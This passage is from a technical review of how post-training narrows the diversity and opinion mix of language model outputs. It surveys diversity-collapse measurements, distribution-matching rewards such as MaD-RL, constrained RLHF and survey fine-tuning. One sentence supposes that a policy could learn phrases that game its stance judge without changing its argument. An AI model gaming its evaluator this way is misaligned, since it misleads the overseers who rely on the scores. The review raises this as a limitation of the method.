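*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks the loss of output diversity stage by stage in Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. It compares three seven-billion-parameter lineages. The Think lineage learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, and the Instruct lineage from about 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The RL-Zero lineage went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

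The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

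Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training and ended with nearly the same amount of variety, but they lost it at different points in training. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Two teacher models from related model families write similar answers, so a model that imitates them has little variety left for DPO to remove.

The comparison is complicated because fine-tuning for Instruct began from the fine-tuned Think model, not the base model. The −38 is therefore the net result of two rounds of fine-tuning. The second round typically recovered about 40% of what the first had lost, which is fair evidence that broader examples can widen a model's output again. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly finds that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to narrow output. Depending on the model and the dataset,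 the output can be more or less varied than the target, and fine-tuning can bring it closer in either case.

RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning can preserve most of the variety in answers, but its rewards were for tasks such as mathematics, code and following instructions, so it provides little evidence about rewards learned from labelers' opinions. Its models were also much less reliable, with 50% to 61% accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

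Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. About 83% remained on a test of following formatting instructions, and between 57% and 64% on mathematics. On two programming benchmarks, 38% and less than 10% remained, so most of the variety lost there was in wrong answers.

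Contested questions have no answer key, so nobody can make the same calculation for them. Think also had some of its largest losses of variety on these questions, with a fall of 78% on prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes controversial topics. Part of that fall could come from losing rambling or irrelevant text. Think's answers to these prompts still contradicted one another fairly often, which could mean that several stances survived or that the model was inconsistent. Instruct's answers contradicted one another less. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures detect narrowing but don't identify which perspectives disappeared.

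### Views that a model can describe but does not sample

A stance that never appears in a model's answers may still be recoverable from the model. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o answer 100 opinion questions from Pew surveys. They had it answer each question as 100 different people, described by attributes such as age, income and party, and pooled the answers. They also used a single prompt to ask it for the percentage of the public that would choose each option.

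They compared both results with the real survey using total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions identical. The pooled answers were 0.46 away from the survey, and the description was 0.22 away. The pooled answers did badly partly because they hardly varied. When the researchers asked the same question 50 times for the same described person, all 50 answers were identical in 57% of cases. Matching the described people to the actual respondents did not help. Even on the 25 questions that the model described worst, the description was closer to the survey, at 0.34 compared with 0.49 for the pooled answers.

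GPT-4o also failed at much simpler sampling tasks. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. It could describe such distributions almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence that it knew them, since the instructions presumably stated the percentages. The survey result is more informative because the model had to supply the percentages itself.

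Post-training made sampling worse. Jang and colleagues compared three smaller base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and the average distance from the stated target rose from about 0.2 to between 0.34 and 0.54. One of the three, from Mistral, had no RLHF stage, so RLHF cannot be the only cause. In OLMo-2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, the distance grew at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Further pretraining on code did not worsen sampling in another model. The researchers also added the weight changes from fine-tuning to a base model in varying amounts, with the prompt held fixed, and larger amounts generally made sampling worse. But the base models also sampled poorly and failed on two of the five targets.

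On the car question, a model that argues for closure every time might therefore still report that a large minority opposes it. Some of the answers missing from a model's samples are easy to elicit. Varying the option order, the question's phrasing and the position of the personal description between calls cut the distance for pooled answers from 0.46 to 0.36.

A description is a limited substitute, though. On a yes-or-no question, an error of 0.22 would turn a 60–40 split into 82–18 or 38–62. Nobody can check the description for a population that has never answered a survey. A model could also know that 40% of residents oppose a ban without being able to explain their reasons well.

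### Labelers' taste for typical text

Preference training favours some answers over others that are just as good, and Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer one reason why. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, they found that labelers tend to prefer text to which base models assign high probability, even when choosing between equally correct answers. A reward model that predicted the labelers perfectly would therefore still reward conventional answers.

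The effect can be large under the standard objective. Suppose that labelers have no preference between the two stances on cars, but that their taste for familiar text adds α · log π_ref(y|x) to each answer's score. Putting that score into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β)

With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6. Training then turns a reference model that argues for closure 60% of the time into a policy that does so 92% of the time, although no labeler took a side. These numbers are illustrative and depend on the assumption that a taste for familiar wording extends to familiar opinions. A minority opinion written in conventional prose might lose much less of its share.

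Zhang and colleagues also proposed verbalised sampling, a workaround that needs no training. The prompt asks for several answers in one response, each with a probability, and the user or a program then draws one according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities. On the Pew questions, Jang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between this method and their own description prompt.

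Asking for probabilities may add little when the aim is to collect many different answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the original verbalised-sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o reached 93% coverage with the plain request and 78% with verbalised sampling. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%. Most of the variety seems to come from asking for a list. Probabilities are useful when somebody needs proportions, as on the car question, though the survey results suggest they are only rough estimates.

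### Both sides in one answer

Some of the narrowing may come from balanced answers, which vary little between samples but each contain several views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that such answers explain much of the apparent loss. The study asked the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and its chat version 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, five times each. The base model mostly answered with a plain yes or no. The chat model presented both sides much more often, and its answers to the same question agreed with each other more often and were about 11 times as long.

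In a second set of open-ended questions, the researchers looked for useful information in the base model's answers that the chat model had left out, and found little. The base model answers with a lot of information that the chat model had left out were mostly unhelpful.

Preference training could well produce this shift. Sorensen and colleagues suggested that RLHF may lead to Overton pluralism to the extent that users prefer it. If labelers see a balanced answer to the car question among the candidates, it could win comparisons in the same way as closure with exemptions, by being both camps' second choice.

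The evidence comes from small, old models and two English datasets. An answer that presents both sides is also not always a good one; for example, one of the 434 questions is about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. The classification records only whether both sides appear, not whether people on each side would recognise the arguments as their own.

A benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026) measures coverage more directly, by scoring how much of a set of viewpoints a response includes. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a moderate negative correlation between these scores and political neutrality, so an answer that sounds neutral may cover fewer views. For example, "It depends on local circumstances" is a neutral answer to the car question, but it includes none of the reasons people have for their views.

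Coverage also becomes harder as the number of perspectives grows. With five perspectives to cover, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* averaged 23.2 when the prompt explicitly asked for several perspectives and 41.3 after training for coverage. With ten, the averages fell to 14.4 and 24.0.

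## Stance-distribution matching and MaD-RL: rewarding a set of answers for its mix

Standard RLHF scores each answer on its own. An argument for closing the city centre gets the same score whether the model writes it once in ten attempts or every time, so these scores can't correct how often each view appears. Two methods published in 2026 add a reward that depends on the model's other answers. A developer chooses a target mix of categories and has the model write several answers. A program or a second model sorts the answers into those categories. An answer gets a bonus if its category is rarer than the target requires and a penalty if it is more common.

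### Four ways to reward a rare category

At Amazon, Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025) introduced an early version of this reward, called Group-Aware Policy Optimization (GAPO), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*. GAPO aims for an even spread over all valid answers. If a question has five valid answers, a response earns 0.2 minus the share of responses in its group that gave the same answer, so an answer that makes up half the group earns −0.3. Anschel and colleagues report that the method also made responses to open-ended prompts more diverse, without lowering accuracy on four standard benchmarks. However, its only target is an even split, which would be wrong for a city that divides 60–40.

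*MaD-RL*, by researchers at Meta, extends the reward to any target distribution. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, usually 16. A fixed rule assigns each answer to a category, and the algorithm calculates each category's share of the group. It computes a reward from the gap between each category's share and its target, combines that with a reward for doing the task well, and passes the total to GRPO. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with above-average rewards more probable.

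The researchers derive the reward from D, a measure of the distance between the target distribution P* and the policy's distribution P over categories. An answer in category z receives a reward of −∂D/∂P(z), the rate at which D falls as that category becomes more common. They add a constant so that the reward is zero when the two distributions match. If P were known exactly, an ordinary policy-gradient update with this reward would be a step of gradient descent on D.

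Suppose the target for the car question is 50% for full closure, 30% for closure with exemptions and 20% for no closure. The model writes 16 answers, which split 12, 3 and 1, or 75%, 18.75% and 6.25%. The table shows the rewards under the four distances in the paper. "Forward" and "reverse" mean the same as before, except that the target replaces the reference model.

| Distance | Reward for category z | Closure (12 answers) | Exemptions (3) | No closure (1) |
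|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | P*(z) − P(z) | −0.25 | +0.11 | +0.14 |
| Forward KL | P*(z) / P(z) − 1 | −0.33 | +0.60 | +2.20 |
| Reverse KL | log P*(z) − log P(z) | −0.41 | +0.47 | +1.16 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ · log[ (P*(z) + P(z)) / 2P(z) ] | −0.09 | +0.13 | +0.37 |

The squared-error reward is GAPO's reward with a general target. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so their relative sizes within a row matter more than their absolute sizes. Squared error depends on the gap between target and share in percentage points, so the lone answer against closure earns only about 1.2 times as much as an answer for exemptions. Forward KL depends on the ratio of target to share, so the lone answer earns 3.7 times as much as an answer for exemptions.

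No reward can make a stance more likely if it is absent from the group. If the answers split 13, 3 and 0, the update has no answer against closure to reinforce. A stance the model takes 1% of the time is missing from 85% of groups of 16. If all 16 answers favour closure, they all earn the same distributional reward, and subtracting the average reduces it to zero. The model therefore has to produce every wanted stance fairly often before this training begins.

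### Tests with languages instead of opinions

The categories in Meta's experiments were languages, and the task reward was for correctness. The experiments didn't involve opinions or a reward model trained on human preferences. They show how well the algorithm controls proportions when a program can identify the category and check the answer.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on two sets of mathematics problems and one of programming problems. It could write its mathematics solutions in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi or French, and its programs in Python, C++, Java, Go or JavaScript. The test prompts did not request a language. One target gave each language 20%, and the other excluded two languages (English and Chinese for mathematics, Python and C++ for programming) and gave the remaining three a third each.

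The original model wrote almost everything in English or Python, so it would have had the problem of absent categories. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned it on correct solutions in all five languages. They chose the checkpoint with the best coverage because the most accurate one used only its strongest language.

Reinforcement learning for correctness alone then undid much of this balance. The model moved towards Chinese on the easier mathematics set, towards Spanish on the harder one, and back to Python for programming. Every run with the even target ended closer to an even mix than the best correctness-only run did. On the easier mathematics set, the median Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target was below 0.005 under all four rewards. With five languages at 20% each, this means each language's share was typically within about four percentage points of its target.

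The rewards differed more clearly on the target with excluded languages. In programming, reverse KL reduced the divergence to 0.006, compared with 0.095 for squared error. Reverse KL gave the closest fit in five of the six combinations of dataset and target, while squared error gave the worst in four.

Accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with correctness-only training. On the harder mathematics set, for example, median accuracy was 38% to 45%, compared with 47% for correctness-only training. Some of this loss may come from the target itself, since a model that is best at Python will solve fewer problems if it has to use Go. Compared with the fine-tuned starting model, accuracy ranged from 0.2 points lower to 10.4 points higher. On a contested question, the corresponding loss would be a lower score from the reward model whenever the target calls for a stance that labelers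 liked less.

These measures of fit pool 800 test answers, four to each of 200 problems. A model that always solved one problem in Hindi and another in French could do well on them without varying its answers to any single problem. A simpler experiment tested variation on a single question more directly, for instance by asking the model to name one of the five oceans. On new topics, the best average divergence was 0.047, and sampling noise alone would produce about 0.017. When the prompt no longer listed the valid answers, the best figure rose to 0.141, and between 10% and 24% of answers fell outside the valid set. Opinion questions usually resemble this harder version, since people who ask about a car ban rarely list the acceptable positions.

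Despite the preparation, a language with a positive target fell below 2% of answers in some runs. *MaD-RL* describes this as an important limitation.

### How comparison within a group distorts the target

Even if every category appears, GRPO's comparison with the group average can shift the result. The comparison is harmless when an answer's reward depends only on that answer. But with frequency rewards, an extra answer for closure lowers the rewards of all the other answers for closure. This lowers the group average, which makes the extra answer look better by comparison. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that GRPO therefore credits an answer for reducing the others' rewards, when it should penalize the answer for doing so.

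The effect is easiest to see with two answers, one for closure and one against. Each has a share of one half, so their squared-error rewards differ only in the target. If the target favours closure, the update does too, however common closure already is. Applied to the squared-error reward in the worked example, the theory of Gao and colleagues implies that training settles near 52/30/18 with groups of 16, instead of 50/30/20. With groups of four it settles at 67/27/7, and with groups of two at 100% closure. (These figures leave out the KL penalty and GRPO's division by the standard deviation.)

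Their correction, Team-GRPO, credits each answer in proportion to how much it changes the group's average reward. They tested it on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international survey questions, using a nine-billion-parameter model and two samples per question. Before training, the squared error from the distribution of human answers was 0.20. GRPO raised it to 0.49 by collapsing onto the majority answer, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08. That is still sizeable, equivalent to an error of 20 percentage points on a question with two options.

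This is better evidence about opinions than the language experiments, though the surveys supplied both the possible answers and the target mix. Training on open questions also requires a way to identify stances in prose, and most preference training has to improve other qualities besides the mix.

### A limit on how far the mix may move

Dierking and colleagues, whose experiments on steerability used one-sided training, also proposed a way to keep a reward model from deciding the mix of stances. Let p_π(s|x) be the probability that the policy π takes stance s in answer to prompt x, and let q(s|x) be the developer's target. They maximise the standard objective under a constraint:

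maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )  subject to  KL( p_π ‖ q ) ≤ ε

The tolerance ε sets how far the mix may differ from the target. If the target is 60–40, a tolerance of 0.02 allows between about 50% and 70% of answers to favor closure, and a tolerance of zero requires an exact match. The constraint has no effect if ordinary RLHF already satisfies it.

If it does not, the best policy has a simple form. Writing π_RLHF for the best policy without the constraint, p_RLHF for its mix of stances and p_ε for the best mix that the constraint allows, they prove that an answer y with stance s has the probability

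π_ε(y|x) = π_RLHF(y|x) · p_ε(s|x) / p_RLHF(s|x)

Suppose 95% of answers from ordinary RLHF favor closure and the constraint lowers that to 60%. The constrained policy then multiplies the probability of every text for closure by 60/95 and the probability of every text against it by 40/5. An argument against closure that was three times as likely as another under RLHF remains three times as likely. The proof splits the divergence from π_RLHF into one part for the mix of stances and another for the texts within each stance. The constraint affects only the mix, so the best policy keeps the texts within each stance in their RLHF proportions.

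A further theorem gives the mix itself:

p_ε(s|x) ∝ p_RLHF(s|x)^(1−w) · q(s|x)^w

The target's weight w lies between 0 and 1, and a tighter tolerance raises it. With a 95–5 split from RLHF, a 50–50 target and w = 0.5, the two stances get unnormalized values of √(0.95 × 0.5) = 0.69 and √(0.05 × 0.5) = 0.16. Normalizing these gives a split of about 81–19, which is much closer to RLHF's split than to the target.

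For training, the researchers replace the constraint with a second penalty, γ · KL( p_π ‖ q ), which gives a solution of the same form, with w = γ / (β + γ). In the example, bringing closure down to 60% requires a w of about 0.86, so γ must be about six times β.

This penalty keeps a minority stance from disappearing when the KL penalty is very weak. Under the standard objective, the lower-scoring stance disappears as β approaches zero. With the added penalty and γ fixed, each stance's share instead approaches a value proportional to q(s|x) · exp( M(s) / γ ), where M(s) is the highest score of any answer with that stance. For example, if the best answers for and against closure score 0.405 and 0, the target is even and γ is 1, the split approaches 60–40, which matches the labelers' split.

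Stance-distribution matching can therefore produce the same result as the preference matching of Xiao and colleagues, but over stances rather than texts. A stance then doesn't gain share because it can be worded in more ways. Dierking and colleagues prove that splitting an answer into equally good paraphrases leaves the shares of the stances unchanged, as long as the paraphrases' total probability under the reference model equals the original answer's.

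The protection is not absolute. If the best answer against closure scores five points lower, the same formula leaves it with 0.7% of answers.

That weakness is useful when a common view is harmful. Suppose a fifth of residents want people to slash the tyres of anyone who drives into the closed zone. A model that matched the population exactly would recommend this in a fifth of its answers. With a penalty of limited strength, and if this recommendation scores five points lower than the other answers, its share falls to about 0.2%. The developer could also set that stance's target to zero. *MaD-RL* tests a related safeguard, in which only correct answers earn a distributional bonus. A developer could replace the correctness check with a check for harm.

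The reward model cannot reliably make this distinction by itself, though. Labelers who strongly support the ban may also give low scores to peaceful opposition, and the formula treats a low score the same whatever the reason. Somebody has to decide separately which views are unacceptable and which are merely unpopular.

### Who chooses the target

The training algorithm requires a q but provides no basis for choosing it. A developer could copy the labelers' votes, use survey results, give each stance equal weight or consult the public.

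Even when the population is agreed, the target is rarely exact because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, a human distribution estimated from observations is uncertain. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen residents favour closure, the usual 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. A tolerance of 0.02 covers almost exactly that range, so a tighter match would mostly reproduce sampling noise.

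*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) discusses a method that builds the target from a separate language model for each community, weighting each model's output by the community's share of the population. This adds the assumption that each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. Even with the right proportions of suburban and city-centre residents, the target for the car question would be wrong if the suburban model caricatured suburban opinion.

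A stronger objection is that whoever controls the target can also use it to remove a view. Meta's experiments included targets of zero for English and Python, and the same procedure could remove criticism of a government from a model's answers. A partial reply is that ordinary RLHF also has a target, but an unstated one. An explicit target is a short list of numbers that a developer can publish and outsiders can dispute. Publishing the numbers wouldn't make them fair, but it would make deliberate exclusion easier to detect.

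### Two judges and a pooled count

Dierking and colleagues applied their penalty to prose using two language-model judges, both GPT-5.6-Luna but with different instructions. The first rates each training question from 0 to 3 for how strongly it engages the targeted CDEval dimension, and the distributional reward applies only to questions rated 2 or 3. The second places each answer on a seven-point scale between the dimension's two poles. It also flags answers that are off-topic, incoherent, generic or otherwise unusable, and the algorithm gives these a fixed penalty that leaves them with a lower reward than any usable answer.

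The relevance judge is instructed to check whether people at the two ends of the scale would reliably answer differently. This test doesn't separate disputes about values from disputes about facts. A question about whether a car ban would reduce pollution could pass, and training would then push the model to give both answers regardless of the evidence. The CDEval questions mostly avoided this problem, but general use would need another filter to remove questions that evidence can settle.

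*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) leaves that decision until somebody uses the model. Its method, MoDA, trains one model under six numbered roles and rewards a sufficiently good answer for differing in meaning from the other five. An application can request the roles when variety is useful and omit them for a factual question such as Einstein's birthday. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with about 18 before training. MoDA has no target proportions, so it could help a council collect arguments about cars but not control how often each side appears.

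Errors by the stance judge would distort the target, and more sampling wouldn't correct them. Suppose the judge labels every answer for closure correctly but labels a fifth of the answers against it as favourable, perhaps because they begin by conceding that clean air matters. When the judge scores the mix as 60–40, the true mix is 50–50. The policy could also learn phrases that change the judge's rating without changing the argument. Since the same judge scored the answers in training and in the final test, the reported results would not reveal either problem. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the improvement with this judge and suggest testing others.

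Estimating the mix separately for each question would take many samples, so the researchers pooled the ratings across all relevant questions. At each update, the model answered eight questions eight times each. The algorithm kept a running count of stances, weighted towards roughly the last 256 rated answers. To the reward model's score for an answer with stance s, it added log q(s) − log p(s), where p(s) is that stance's share of the count. This added term is the reverse-KL reward from the table, with a different way of counting.

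Pooling weakens the requirement, because a model could always support closing the city centre and always oppose a congestion charge, and the combined count would still be even. The rewards may not correct this, because the algorithm compares each answer with the other seven answers to the same question. If all eight take the same position, they earn the same distributional reward, which cancels out in the comparison. The theorems above concern a separate target for each question, and the researchers state that these theorems do not describe the optimum of the pooled version.

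The preliminary evaluation consists of two training runs with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. In one, the reward model favoured competitive achievement and the target concerned attitudes to hierarchy. In the other, the reward model favoured indulgence and the target concerned individualism. Both targets gave half the weight to each side and none to the neutral midpoint.

| Run | Default on the rewarded pole | KL divergence from the target on the other dimension |
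|---|---|---|
| Achievement rewarded, hierarchy matched | 43% → 97% | 0.58 → 0.24 |
| Indulgence rewarded, individualism matched | 82% → 91% | 1.12 → 0.67 |

The reward model had its intended effect in both runs, so the distributional reward did not stop ordinary preference training from working. On hierarchy, most of the model's answers took one side at the start of training, and by the end a substantial number took each side.

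The individualism result is weaker than it looks, because the improvement came mainly from a fall in neutral answers, from 24% to 14%. The target for neutral answers was practically zero, so they contribute heavily to the divergence. By a rough calculation from the reported figures, they account for nearly all of the initial divergence of 1.12 and about 0.56 of the final 0.67. Among answers that took a side, the fit apparently did not improve and may have worsened slightly. Dierking and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to a conflict between the two goals, since many questions about individualism also involve indulgence.

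Both comparisons are between the start and end of training. Without a run that used the same reward model but no distributional reward, it is hard to tell how much of the change the new reward caused. The researchers also do not settle whether the method preserves steerability. It might, because the model still writes answers on both sides, but a model can vary its default answers without following instructions well.

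### Does anyone want a random draw?

Even a perfect match would make the model awkward to use for advice, because two councillors who asked the same question about the car ban could receive opposite recommendations by chance.

Dierking and colleagues defend pooling partly on these grounds. They argue that a model can take the same position each time someone repeats a request, as long as perspectives appear in the target proportions across all the questions that involve a value. This would limit the model's overall tilt and give each user consistent answers, but it would not help a councillor who cares about only one of those questions. The proportions would also hold for the mix of questions used in training, which may differ from what people ask. If the model took one side on the most popular questions and the other side on obscure ones, most users would see only the first side.

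For advice, an Overton answer, which sets out the main positions, is usually better. The same algorithm can reward such answers by treating "both sides" as a category and giving it most of the target distribution. The two runs by Dierking and colleagues instead set the target for the midpoint score to zero. Their judge gave that score both to answers that gave both poles real weight and to answers that engaged neither, so training penalised both kinds. Rewarding balanced answers would require a judge that distinguishes the two kinds and checks whether the arguments are good.

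A proportional mix makes more sense when an answer has to take a side. A teacher might ask for a short speech on the car ban for a debating class without saying which side it should support. A 60–40 or even mix of speeches would keep every class from hearing the same case. Training data for other models would benefit from a mix for the same reason. Wu and Bodhwani note that a single system can pursue several pluralistic aims, so a developer could set one target for requests for advice and another for requests to argue a case. The relevance judge would have to be extended, because it currently rates only whether a question engages a value, not what kind of answer the user wants.

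## Fine-tuning on survey answers

If a survey has recorded how a population splits on a question, a developer can train the model directly on those percentages. This requires no sampling from the model during training, no reward model, and no choice of β. The method resembles the supervised fine-tuning at the start of RLHF, except that the model learns what share of people gave each answer instead of learning one good answer.

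### Why the loss is lowest at the survey's shares

The prompt contains a survey question with lettered options, and the model answers with one letter. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can read its probabilities for A, B and the other letters without sampling. Let p(a) be the share of respondents who chose option a, and q(a) the model's probability for it. The cross-entropy loss for the question is

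L = − Σ p(a) · log q(a)

Suppose 60% of a city's residents choose A, for closing the centre to cars, and 40% choose B, against. If q is the model's probability for A, the loss is

L(q) = −0.6 · log q − 0.4 · log(1 − q)

The slope of the loss is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.6, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.673. The loss rises to 0.693 at an even split, 0.984 at 90–10 and 1.848 at 99–1, and it grows without limit as the probability of the minority's answer approaches zero.

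The same holds for any number of options, because cross-entropy equals the entropy of the survey answers plus KL(p ‖ q), where p is the survey's distribution and q is the model's. Training cannot change the entropy, and the KL term is zero only when the two distributions match. Individual answers work as well as percentages, since 60 examples answered A and 40 answered B give the same average loss as a 60–40 target. Training only on the most popular answer does not preserve the distribution, because the loss is then lowest when the model gives that answer 100% of the time.

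With cross-entropy, every option that some survey respondents chose contributes to the loss, even if the model would rarely give that answer. By contrast, methods that reward a group of sampled answers, such as *MaD-RL*, cannot reinforce a stance that is missing from the group.

### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Much of this work relies on two collections of questions that researchers built to measure models, not to train them. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, which has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of people in the United States, with separate results for 60 demographic groups.

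Survey options often have an order, so they used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another, measured as the amount of probability moved times how far it moves along the scale. If every respondent answered "a great deal", a model that always answered "a fair amount" would be closer than one that always answered "not at all". KL divergence and total variation distance would treat the two models as equally wrong. On a two-option question, the Wasserstein distance between 60–40 and 90–10 is 0.3.

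The nine models tested came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and are now several generations old. On most topics, the models differed from the US public about as much as Democrats differ from Republicans on climate change. Tuning on human feedback widened the gap and moved the models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. One OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, gave more than 99% of its probability to approval of Joe Biden. Describing a group in the prompt brought most models only slightly closer to that group's answers. Every model represented some groups poorly, including people over 65, Mormons and widowed people.

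Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, whose answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians surveyed chose it.

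Naming a country in the prompt moved the model's answers towards those of people in that country, sometimes much too far. When the researchers asked how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74%, whereas about 31% of Russians chose that answer. When they asked in Russian without naming the country, the model's answers remained closer to American opinion than to Russian. Unlike Santurkar and colleagues, Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of RLHF training had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled.

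Santurkar and colleagues warned against indiscriminately optimising models for OpinionQA, partly because matching some groups closely would mean reproducing racist views. But a close match is the aim when predicting survey answers, and later researchers have trained models to achieve it.

### How much of the gap training closes

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Nelson Jo fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on 70% of the OpinionQA questions with the cross-entropy loss. The average Wasserstein distance from the survey was 0.22 before training. Afterwards it was 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on unseen test questions.

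Jo compared this with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. A constant above 1 makes the distribution flatter. Using one constant for all questions reduced the distance to 0.17, so just making the model less confident achieved more than half of the improvement on test questions. Choosing the best constant for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires the true survey answers. Temperature scaling also cannot change which option the model considers most likely. If a model favours the minority's side of a 60–40 question, flattening can bring it to 50–50 at best.

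Jo trained a separate model on each of eight topics and tested it on the other seven. Training on one topic improved results on another in nearly every case. The largest gains were on trust in institutions after training on COVID or politics, and on the culture around technology after training on technology itself. This is probably because opinions on these topics are related, but some of the general improvement may again come from the models' lower confidence.

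Open-ended questions were much harder. Jo used a dataset from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people answer questions such as what people read besides books (49 said magazines and 43 said newspapers). An answer can span several tokens, so the training target specifies the probability of each token given the ones before it. To evaluate the model, Jo generated 100 answers to each question and grouped those with similar meanings. Training reduced the average total variation distance on test questions by only about 0.07, to 0.67. For a fifth of these questions, none of the model's answers matched any human answer. However, Jo had limited computing power and could use only 10% of the questions for training.

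The *Family Feud* model also became worse at creative writing. It cut short about a third of its stories and told jokes without punchlines, probably because it had learned to stop after a few words. The OpinionQA model didn't have this problem, but it became less accurate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the *Family Feud* model became more accurate.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained larger models on more questions. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 training questions from Pew surveys that are not in OpinionQA, with answers from 22 groups defined by traits such as region, education and ideology. The prompt names a group, and training minimises KL( p ‖ q ), where p is the distribution of that group's answers and q is the model's distribution. This is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy. They tested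 the models on OpinionQA and on the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different institution runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance, and the baseline is the best of three simple prompts.

| Model | OpinionQA, prompt only | OpinionQA, trained | GSS, prompt only | GSS, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
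| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Before training, the smallest model was barely better than giving every option the same probability, which would score 0.178 on OpinionQA and 0.208 on the GSS. After training, it did better than the untrained model ten times its size. Resampling the human respondents gives a distance of about 0.03, which is the practical limit, and the trained models are still about three times as far away. On a two-option question, a distance of 0.1 would turn a 60–40 split into 70–30 or 50–50.

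The gains extended to groups that were absent from training. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B closed an average of 47% of the gap between the prompted model and the human limit for the 22 training groups, and 45% for four age bands that were not used as groups in training. To check that the group label mattered, Suh and colleagues compared the model's predictions for one level of education with the real answers of people at another. The errors were larger for levels that were further apart, as they are between real groups, even though the model had trained on only two of the six levels. The model did not show this pattern before fine-tuning.

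More data would probably help, though slowly. Training on a quarter of the dataset gave at least 72% of the improvement from training on all of it. From the trend, the researchers estimate that a dataset 25 times as large would bring Mistral-7B to 0.07.

### More data, more variety

The survey experiments in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* used individual answers instead of percentages. The researchers fine-tuned four models with two to four billion parameters on the GSS, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. They measured the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. It is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 for a 60–40 split and 1 for a model that always gives the same answer.

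Before training, three of the models had a typical collision probability between 1.6 and 2.9 times the human value. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human value on every survey. Training on smaller datasets sometimes widened the gap. On the GSS, one model started close to the human value and rose to 2.2 times that value before falling back.

The researchers also prove that the collision probabilities of the survey and the model cannot differ by more than the square root of KL( p ‖ q ), so bringing the model's shares close to the survey's also corrects its variety. The converse is false, because a model that splits 40–60 has the same collision probability as a population that splits 60–40. The collision results alone therefore do not show that the model's shares match the survey's.

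This kind of error shrinks with more data, whereas preference collapse under standard RLHF does not.

### The cost to other abilities

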